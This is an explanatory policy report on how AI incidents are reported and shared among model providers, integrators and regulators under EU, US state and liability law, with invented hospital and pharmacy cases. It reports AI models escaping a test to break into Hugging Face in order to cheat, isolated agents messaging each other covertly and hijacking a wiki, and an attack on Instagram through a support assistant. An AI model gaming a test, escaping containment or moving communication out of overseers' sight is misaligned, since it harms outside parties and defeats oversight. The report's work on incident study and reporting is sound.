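As part of a larger comparison of AI incidents with US securities filings, Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had themselves reported under 2% of 1,901 incidents. They sorted incidents and warnings to investors into 24 types of risk, such as false information or security weaknesses, and checked whether a company had warned of the relevant type before an incident happened. AI models did most of the sorting, and a human coder agreed closely with them on samples.

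The answer depended on the company's role:

- When the company had provided the AI system, it had already disclosed the type of risk in 58% of incidents.
- When it had both provided and deployed the system, the figure was 38%.
- When it had only deployed the system, the figure was 24%.

One possible explanation is that firms using another company's AI understand its risks less well, or see them as the supplier's problem. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI, such as a provider changing the system without telling them. Tesla probably also raises the figure for providers. It had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, and it would often appear only as a provider because the study does not count private drivers as deployers.

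The percentages are weak evidence about model providers in the sense used here, because the main analysis left out companies that had supplied only an underlying model or other component. Including them added 53 incidents and hardly changed the overall results. The study also covers only companies that file with the US securities regulator, which excludes Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had links to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

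The filings record what a company told investors could go wrong, so they also don't measure blame disputes. A company can give investors an adequate warning while privately insisting that its supplier caused the accident.

Companies rarely gave a useful account of an incident, even when they had already disclosed the risk. They changed their risk warnings to mention the particular technology, product or harm after only 23 of the 1,901 incidents, about 1%. Meta warned investors about attacks on AI agents in January 2026, three months before hackers took over Instagram accounts through conversations with its support assistant, so the study counts that risk as disclosed in advance. Meta revised the warning in its next filing but added nothing about this kind of attack, so another company with a similar assistant could not have learned from the filing how the hackers got in.

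## Who must report an AI incident, and does the report reach the other companies?

Filings for investors are a poor way to warn other companies about a dangerous product. Newer laws require AI companies to report some incidents to safety regulators, but they rarely require anyone to warn other companies that use the same model.

An invented accident shows how these laws work. A hospital in Lyon uses an AI assistant to rank the patients waiting in its emergency department. A software company, the integrator, built the assistant on another company's general-purpose model. The assistant rates a man with chest pain as non-urgent, and the four-hour wait permanently damages his heart. A nurse had noted that the pain was spreading to his left arm, but the assistant's summary left this out. The integrator blames a recent update to the model, while the model provider blames the integrator's settings,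 which cut long notes short. The hospital isn't sure that the assistant was at fault, because its staff could have overruled the ranking.

### When the European rules apply

The EU AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that triage emergency patients. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

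| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Duties of companies that make general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Incident reports by makers of high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties of suppliers and deployers (Articles 25 and 26) for listed uses such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

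The date for Article 73 is hard to reconcile with the later ones, because the article covers only high-risk systems and the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats the reporting duty as already in force for AI in many regulated products. A company could argue that it has no high-risk systems to report on until the later dates, though a cautious one would report anyway. For simplicity, this section assumes that the accident in Lyon happens in January 2028 and that the assistant is not a medical device.

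### Who would report the accident in Lyon?

The Act calls the integrator the "provider" of the assistant, and it gives each of the three organisations a different duty.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline for a serious injury | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26(5) | Hospital | It identifies a serious incident | Immediately | Integrator, then any importer or distributor and the national authority |
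| Article 73 | Integrator | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days at most | National authority |
| Article 55 | Model provider, if its model carries "systemic risk" | A serious incident involving its model | "Without undue delay"; 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office |

Under Article 26(5) of the amended Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the hospital must tell the integrator about an incident before it tells the authorities. The hospital doesn't have to tell the model provider, whose name it may not know.

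The integrator's duties are the most detailed. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the integrator can send an incomplete report first and complete it later, so an unsettled dispute about the cause doesn't justify a delay. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also inform the authorities before changing the assistant in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This would help anyone who wanted to run a replay test like the one in the pharmacy case. But the rule applies only to the integrator, so the model provider could retire the old version of its model in the meantime.

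The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but only providers of the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk", have to report incidents to it. They can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025. The code gives a provider 15 days to report a serious injury, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. The provider must describe the chain of events, supply a root cause analysis and include whatever it knows about related near misses. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

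Under the code, providers should also look for incidents in sources such as news reports, and tell integrators and users how to report problems. Otherwise, the model provider might never hear about the man in Lyon. The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. Meta refused to sign it. xAI accepted just one chapter, on safety and security, but that chapter contains the commitment on incidents.

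The integrator and the model provider would therefore send their accounts to different regulators. The integrator would tell the French authority that the model's update caused the error, and the provider would tell the AI Office that the integrator's settings did. But the Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident. If the French authority can't finish its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can also ask the AI Office to obtain that information.

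If one company had made both the model and the assistant, the AI Office would usually have received the integrator's report as well, under a change the European Union made in 2026. A single regulator is therefore most likely to receive both reports when there are no separate companies to blame each other.

### Must a company first decide that its AI caused the harm?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" serious harm. This weakens the 15-day reporting limit, which starts when the integrator, or in some cases the hospital, becomes aware of a serious incident. An integrator that believes the hospital's staff caused the delay can claim to know about an injury but not about a serious incident.

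The integrator would be taking a risk by staying silent, because a "reasonable likelihood" of a link is enough to require a report. The link can be indirect, so a wrong ranking that misled a nurse would count. The hospital might also have told the authority already, so the authority might notice that the integrator had not. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025). If the man had died, the integrator would have had to report as soon as it suspected a link, and within 10 days at most. The need to decide on a cause is therefore a bigger obstacle to reporting after an injury than after a death.

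Other reporting laws depend less on the company's own judgement. American carmakers must report a death or injury if someone alleges that a defect caused it. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer that isn't sure whether an incident is reportable must report it.

The medical device rules could easily apply to a triage assistant. In that case, Article 73 would not require the integrator to report the man's heart damage, because for medical devices the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The integrator would report the injury to the health authorities instead. Other hospitals might be better off under the device rules, because a device manufacturer that takes corrective action to prevent serious harm must send its users a safety notice.

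The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, and released a draft that September with a standard reporting form (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* objects that the draft assumes a "simplistic one-on-one causality map" and single failures, when some of the worst risks come from AI systems affecting each other. The objection also applies to ordinary interaction failures. If the model's update and the integrator's settings were each harmless alone, an accurate report of which system failed would have to describe both.

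### What would the other companies learn?

Most of the information that companies must share under the AI Act goes from supplier to customer, before any accident. Article 53 requires model providers to give integrators documentation on their models' capabilities and limitations. Article 25 requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs to comply with the Act. The European Union added AI models to the list of supplies covered by this rule in 2026 and introduced fines for breaking it.

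The integrator in Lyon could argue that its agreement must cover the model provider's logs, since it can't properly investigate an incident without them. But the article doesn't mention logs, so the integrator would be wise to negotiate for them before an incident happens.

Article 25 also applies when a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting an ordinary chatbot for triage. The original maker must then tell that company about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless the maker has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A maker that forbids medical uses in its terms may therefore owe less information to a customer that ignores the ban, even though that customer's patients need the information most.

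After the accident, if the integrator has reason to think that the assistant breaks the Act's requirements, it must correct the assistant and inform the other hospitals that use it. An integrator that blames the model has an incentive to delay that conclusion.

Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires anybody to warn other companies that use the same model in their products, such as a firm that uses the updated model to summarise hospital patients' notes at discharge. By contrast, when several American carmakers use the same defective part, the component maker must file a report that the regulator publishes.

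Outsiders have also learned little from real reports to the AI Office. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. They did so to cheat on the test, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The public did not learn whose models were responsible until OpenAI disclosed five days later that they were its own, as Arnold and Llerena recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

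OpenAI also told the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Arnold and Llerena conclude that companies need stronger duties to share information. OpenAI's public account was much more useful to other companies than a confidential report would have been.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". By November the Commission was asking both OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected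 the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The reports it already had evidently did not contain all of this information.

### California, New York and Illinois

If the hospital were in Sacramento, California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require anybody to report the accident. The law has been in force since January 2026, and it covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report only "critical safety incidents". As Sidhu and colleagues set out, there are four kinds:

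- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this kills or injures somebody.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and materially increases catastrophic risk.

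The wrong ranking fits none of these, unless an ordinary mistake counts as a loss of control. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a particular kind, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Even 60 similar injuries at 60 hospitals would probably not qualify.

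The developer must report a qualifying incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office will publish an anonymous summary each year from 2027. An integrator could read about an incident in the summary without learning that it involved the model in its own product.

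New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final one adopts California's definition. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. This deadline is much shorter than California's, but the 72 hours may not have started for a developer that is still arguing about what happened.

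Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors might notice that a developer handles complaints from integrators badly, but a yearly audit is too slow to warn a hospital.

The state laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, which a small company selling hospital software is unlikely to cause, so they focus on large developers. But they don't require the integrator or the hospital to report, so a dispute between the integrator and its model provider could stay private. If the assistant counted as a medical device, the FDA's reporting rules would apply instead.

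One advantage of California's law over the EU's is that developers must report certain kinds of deception by a model even if nobody has been hurt. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither law has a general duty to report near misses or a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. A fault that spoils a few answers in each of hundreds of products could therefore go unreported.

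Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Unlike in the American states, the reporting duties they found mostly came from older laws and applied to companies that use or sell AI products. Only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI were in binding law. In many of these places, a hospital or integrator might have to report an accident while the model provider would not.

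### Will Europe's new liability rules encourage sharing?

The man in Lyon could also sue. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it online. He would have to prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that anyone was careless.

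The integrator is liable if the assistant was defective. The model provider is liable too if a defect in its model made the assistant defective, but it has a defence if the defect came from the assistant's design or from the integrator's instructions. If both are liable, the man can claim the full amount from either. A contract can't reduce what they owe him. The cap on liability in a model provider's terms might still limit what the integrator recovers from the provider, so the two companies would still have reason to dispute how much each pays.

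The directive also makes it harder for a company to win by withholding evidence. Once the man has presented enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that its product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the man shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

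There is a good case that this will increase sharing. In the earlier example, the component maker gained from hiding an old test result because its opponent might never find it. Under the directive, refusing to disclose the result could make the company lose the case. A company also needs records to rebut a presumption, which gives model providers a reason to keep logs for longer than 30 days. An integrator that is liable for the whole assistant has more reason to demand a contractual right to those logs. Because the man can collect from either company, the two could argue about their shares after he has his money.

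There is also a strong case that lawsuits hinder safety learning. The evidence goes to the court and the plaintiff's lawyers, and judges can restrict its use to protect trade secrets, so engineers at other companies may never see it. The model provider's best defence is to blame the assistant's design, which gives it a reason to test only for faults on the integrator's side, even if the real problem is the combination of model and assistant.

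Reporting incidents honestly could also become riskier for companies. A court presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. An integrator that admits such a breach in its Article 73 report may give the man his best evidence. The Commission's form for incidents with general-purpose models states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This statement offers less protection than the American statute that keeps NTSB crash reports out of damages suits, because a court could still consider the facts in the company's report.

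The directive will probably do more to improve companies' records than to spread warnings. It requires EU countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, but the judgments will come years after the accidents. No court has applied the new rules yet, so there is no evidence of how companies will respond.

### Can an incident report record a disagreement?

Even if every company reported, the reports might be hard to compare. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues reviewed definitions, classifications and reporting systems and found inconsistencies in all of them. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD and the AI Act require actual harm. If a nurse in Lyon had caught the wrong ranking in time, the event would have counted as an incident only under the database's definition, although the OECD's monitor could have listed it as a "hazard", an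 event that might have led to harm. Sidhu and colleagues also found that mature high-risk industries collect near misses, but no widely used system does so for AI. They proposed monitoring guidelines and a standard report form.

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 so that countries could collect comparable information. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to be consistent with it, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025).

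A useful record of the accident in Lyon would include both suspected causes, which company blames each one, and whether anybody had tested the new model with the old settings. It would also include the model's exact version, so that other integrators could check whether they use it.

The OECD's definition of an incident allows for this, because it covers harm that "one or more AI systems" led to, directly or indirectly. Whoever files the report doesn't have to decide who was at fault first, and can include both explanations in the written description. But people searching for accidents linked to the model's update would find this one only if the description mentioned the update.

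Public databases record companies' roles better than they record causes. The AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer, deployer and victims separately, so its editors can record a company's role before anybody has proved it. OpenAI appears in all three roles in the entry on the Hugging Face attack. An entry on the Lyon accident could name all three organisations, but these fields wouldn't show that they disagreed. The OECD's incident monitor also explains why each event counts as an incident or a hazard. Its AI-written explanation of the Hugging Face attack attributes the harm directly to a malfunction. That was reasonable once OpenAI had accepted responsibility, but the monitor's summary of the PocketOS deletion gave a cause that nobody had established.

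The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database hosts, comes closer to fitting the dispute in Lyon because it labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential". An editor could list the model's update and the integrator's settings as two potential causes and change the labels after a test. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the database offers several taxonomies because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

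The Commission's draft form for Article 73 has five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system (OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025)). The integrator fills it in, so the model provider's explanation appears in the report only if the integrator includes it. In aviation, a country that rejects another country's comments on its crash report is supposed to append them to the report. Article 73 gives the model provider no similar right to respond, and the provider may not know that the integrator has blamed its model.

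## Which rules would let companies learn before fault is settled?

Five arrangements could get the facts about an AI accident to other companies sooner than existing laws do: confidential reporting, early compensation, an independent investigator, information sharing among companies, and better contracts. Most already exist in other fields, with mixed results.

### Confidential reports to a neutral agency

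In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later TWA Flight 514 hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes the warning in its history of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has taken confidential reports from pilots, mechanics, controllers and others since 1976.

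NASA runs the system because the FAA, which punishes violations, decided that people would report more freely to someone else. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes the names from each report and returns the identifying part to the sender as a receipt. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source and make a finding against the pilot. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within 10 days and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes on reports of either with the names attached.

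By the end of 2023, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. NASA can't order fixes, but some alerts lead to them quickly. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

The reports are a poor guide to how often events happen. NASA doesn't verify them, and the FAA warns that many events go unreported and that some people report partly to protect themselves. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded many aircraft rather than because flying became much safer.

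An AI version of ASRS could accept near-miss reports from engineers at the model provider and the integrator, and from the nurses or pharmacists who use the product. ASRS protects individuals, so companies would need a separate waiver for late or missing reports to regulators. The agency would also have to keep the model's version in each published report. ASRS removed the make and model of aircraft until 1995, but an AI report without the model's version would be nearly useless to another integrator. The version name also identifies the provider, so the provider would get less anonymity than the integrator and might want a broader waiver in return.

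The aviation waiver is narrow and doesn't stop an injured person from suing, which weakens the objection that immunity excuses carelessness. The environmental self-reporting programme described earlier also suggests that companies disclose more violations when they face a real threat of enforcement and have some protection from it.

### Paying before the argument ends

In July 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals stopped sending most malpractice claims straight to defence lawyers. They investigated each claim, admitted fault and offered compensation if they found an error, and explained and defended their conclusion if they found none. By February 2003 they had linked these investigations to their safety work. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compares claims from before and after the change.

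| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

The comparison can't prove that the programme caused the decline, because malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. But it is good evidence against the fear that admitting errors would lead to many more lawsuits. In *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals’ Malpractice Claims And Costs*, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) used a stronger design, comparing four Massachusetts hospitals with similar hospitals that had no such programme. New claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability didn't get worse at any of them.

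The effect on safety is much less certain. *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* (2016) examined 125 cases at five hospitals and found that the hospitals had identified possible safety improvements in 44% of them. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* reviewed 17 studies of such programmes and other remedies and found that none had measured whether patients did better.

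Michigan's hospitals also employed their doctors and owned their insurer, so one organisation could investigate, apologise and pay. AI companies lack that advantage. *Challenges of Implementing a Communication‐and‐Resolution Program Where Multiple Organizations Must Cooperate* (Mello, Armstrong and colleagues, 2016) describes the closest test of whether separate firms can do this together. Six hospitals and clinics in Washington State tried to run a joint programme with a separate insurer. They resolved some cases well but could not make it work. Distrust, heavy workloads and passive support from senior managers hindered the programme. Mello and colleagues concluded that success probably requires existing trust and clear rules for joint investigations.

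A model provider and an integrator would therefore need to agree in advance who talks to the injured person, who investigates and how they fund the first payment. Early offers could also shortchange people who don't know what their claims are worth. In the New York study, the hospitals thought compensation was due in nine cases but told the patients in only six. The companies could reduce this risk by paying for an independent lawyer and making the first payment without asking the person to give up any claim.

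### An investigator that doesn't sell the product

The US Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest equivalent to the NTSB in computer security. The Biden administration set it up in 2022 with government officials and private experts as members. According to Gizmodo, it reviewed a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 break-in at Microsoft's email service.

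The Microsoft review shows that an outsider can add to a company's own account of an incident. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft published a probable explanation of how they got the key, then found that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It corrected the explanation only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. The board reported that the break-in had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

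The board had no power to demand documents, and the government could remove its members at will. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed them all, midway through a review of Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member said the board had taken a few years to work out how to run investigations, and a former member expected any successors to start from scratch. The department later told senators it would restore the board "at the right time", Cybersecurity Dive reported.

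The Cyber Safety Review Board was still empty in November 2026, when several large computer systems failed within six days. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found that the affected organisations were mostly investigating themselves. The FAA was working with L3Harris, a contractor that had been installing a router at one of the sites involved, to examine a nationwide halt to departures. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, called organisations' explanations of their own failures self-serving, "while perhaps accurate", and argued for an independent board.

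Two bills would create something similar for AI. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI. A bipartisan bill from November would create a joint cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce either bill if it hasn't passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

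Private investigators have shown that the idea can work for AI. OpenAI's first account of the break-in at Hugging Face described a single system straying from its test. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that later reports replaced this account, including an independent one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The investigators published their findings five weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. But a private group can see only what the company agrees to show it, and an integrator with little bargaining power might not get an investigation at all.

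A public board would need the legal power to obtain records from both firms, a budget and membership that one administration can't easily remove, and rules like those of the NTSB's party system. The provider would have to make old model versions available, and the integrator would have to share its prompts, settings and logs. Companies might become more guarded if the board criticised them publicly, as the cyber board criticised Microsoft. Barring the board's conclusions from damages suits, as Congress did for crash reports, would partly address this problem, but companies could still fear bad publicity. The board would be able to investigate only a few cases a year, so it should probably choose faults that may affect many products.

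### Can integrators join the exchange?

Companies in many industries already warn each other about cyberattacks through information-sharing centres. A member reports an attack or a weakness, and the centre's staff remove identifying details and alert the other members. The car industry's centre admits suppliers as well as carmakers, so a component maker and its customers can get the same warning. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* that AI developers can leave sensitive security details out of public documents, especially if they share those details with auditors or information-sharing bodies.

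The leading model providers have their own group, the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 it announced that its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Only companies that develop such models themselves can join, which excludes a small firm that builds a pharmacy assistant on another company's model. The agreement also probably doesn't cover problems like a wrong dose.

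There is little public evidence on whether these exchanges prevent accidents, partly because their members keep the warnings confidential. The best supporting evidence is the carmakers' joint investigation of Takata's airbags. Integrators that use the same AI model are in a similar position to those carmakers, except that they may not know who the others are. The model's provider does know, so it would have to pass on warnings to them. Each integrator would have to report failures in enough detail for others to test for them.

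Rivals that meet to discuss failures could also discuss prices or agree to drop a supplier. A neutral organiser can limit the exchange to versions, symptoms, tests and fixes, and each company can decide on its own whether to keep buying the model. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from competition claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats. An exchange about ordinary medical errors would need its own legal protection, because those errors aren't cyber threats.

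### Five promises to write into the contract

An integrator could get much of this without a new law if its contract with the model provider contained five promises:

- After a report of harm, both firms keep the relevant logs, and the provider keeps the old and new versions of the model in working order until testing ends.
- Engineers from both firms test the model and the settings together, and each firm may add its disagreement to the results.
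- The provider warns other customers using the same version within five days of finding a credible danger, without naming the integrator.
- Either firm may discuss a hazard with regulators, injured people and other users.
- Both firms pay fixed shares of the urgent costs at once and correct the shares later, within a limit.

The first promise fills a gap. Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments on AI governance and found that none fully explains what companies must preserve after stopping a system, or when they may restart it.

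The last promise needs its limit because an unlimited correction would again give companies a reason to hide evidence. In the earlier example, silence cost the component maker $70 million in total. If it started with half of the $100 million bill and a finding of fault could raise that share by at most 15 percentage points, disclosure would cost it at most $65 million, so it would disclose.

The limited correction would also keep some reward for care. The component maker skipped a $6 million test when it bore only half of the $10 million expected loss. If it bore 65%, the test would save it $6.5 million and be worth running. Any limit between 10 and 20 percentage points works with these invented figures. With other figures, there may be no limit that encourages both disclosure and care, so the contract should also remove the limit for a firm that conceals evidence.

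These promises would have to override the usual liability cap of 12 months' fees, and large providers could refuse them. A hospital group or government department has more leverage than a small software company and could require such terms from its suppliers. The EU AI Act lets the AI Office recommend voluntary model terms for contracts between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. No study has tested this combination, so the argument for it relies on the incentives and on the failures that followed when companies lacked such terms.

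### Who could lose from more openness between companies?

Injured people have the most to lose if companies share facts with each other on condition that nobody else sees them. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* cites a study that found malpractice payments were 13% lower in American states whose laws stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. Apologies may have led to quicker, cheaper settlements, or patients may have lost useful evidence.

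A sensible compromise would protect opinions about the cause but keep logs, model versions and raw test results available to the injured person. American law similarly protects the analyses of patient safety organisations, which pool reports from many hospitals, but not a patient's original medical records. A victim's expert with the logs and the same model could run many of the tests that companies would run jointly, roughly as the Benavides family's experts did with Tesla's data. This weakens the objection, which companies may raise, that joint tests would create evidence against them.

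Trade secrets are easier to protect. Another integrator needs to know that a certain model version gives wrong doses when it reads long prescription histories, but it doesn't need the model's weights or the first integrator's full prompt. If the two firms don't trust each other, an independent laboratory can run the tests and report only the error rates.

Privacy is harder to protect, because a replay test may use thousands of patients' messages. Removing names may not stop someone with a rare illness from being identified. The companies could test mainly on invented records with the same structure, strictly limit access to the few real ones, and delete those after the investigation and any lawsuit.

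Small firms could struggle to carry out all these duties. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each company take on the tasks for which it has substantially better information or capability than others in the chain. The model provider would then run most of the tests and warn other customers, while a small integrator would save its records, describe the failure on one standard form and apply the temporary fix.

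### An illustration: the first 30 days

The following procedure is hypothetical. It uses the earlier invented example of a pharmacy assistant that ordered a double dose of blood pressure tablets, but this time the patient takes them and faints. The software company suspects the new model, and the model provider suspects the new settings.

| Day | Software company | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a pharmacist approve any order that differs from the current prescription; saves its logs and settings | Saves its logs and both versions of the model |
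| 3 | Sends the provider, the pharmacies and any responsible regulator a list of facts | Adds its own facts, including when it changed the model |
| 5 | Checks recent orders for other patients who got a wrong dose | Warns other makers of medical products about possible errors with long histories |
| 10 | Runs all four combinations of old and new model and settings with the provider | Supplies the old model and helps run the tests |
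| 15 | Pays half of the patient's immediate costs and gives her the facts | Pays the other half |
| 30 | Publishes a short account with the provider; keeps the pharmacist's check until new tests pass | Updates its warning and tells customers what remains unknown |

The list on day 3 includes the patient's current dose (10 milligrams), the dose the assistant ordered (20 milligrams), and the versions and settings that were running. It leaves out claims that the model "misread" the record or that the settings "confused" it, since those are still theories. Both firms agree that neither the list nor a temporary fix counts as an admission between them. This agreement can't bind the patient or a court, so the firms' lawyers would still need to check how local rules treat repairs and statements.

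As in the earlier example, the tests on day 10 show that wrong doses become common only when the new model runs with the new settings. The software company restores its old settings the same day, without waiting to find out who should pay for the accident. Other integrators learn which combination to test in their own products.

Thirty days may not be enough to find the cause. Airbus's first answer about the Pitot tubes was wrong, and the correction took about six months. The published account should therefore list suspected causes separately from established facts and give a date for the next update. If the firms still disagree, each can add its own explanation while the pharmacist's check continues to protect patients.
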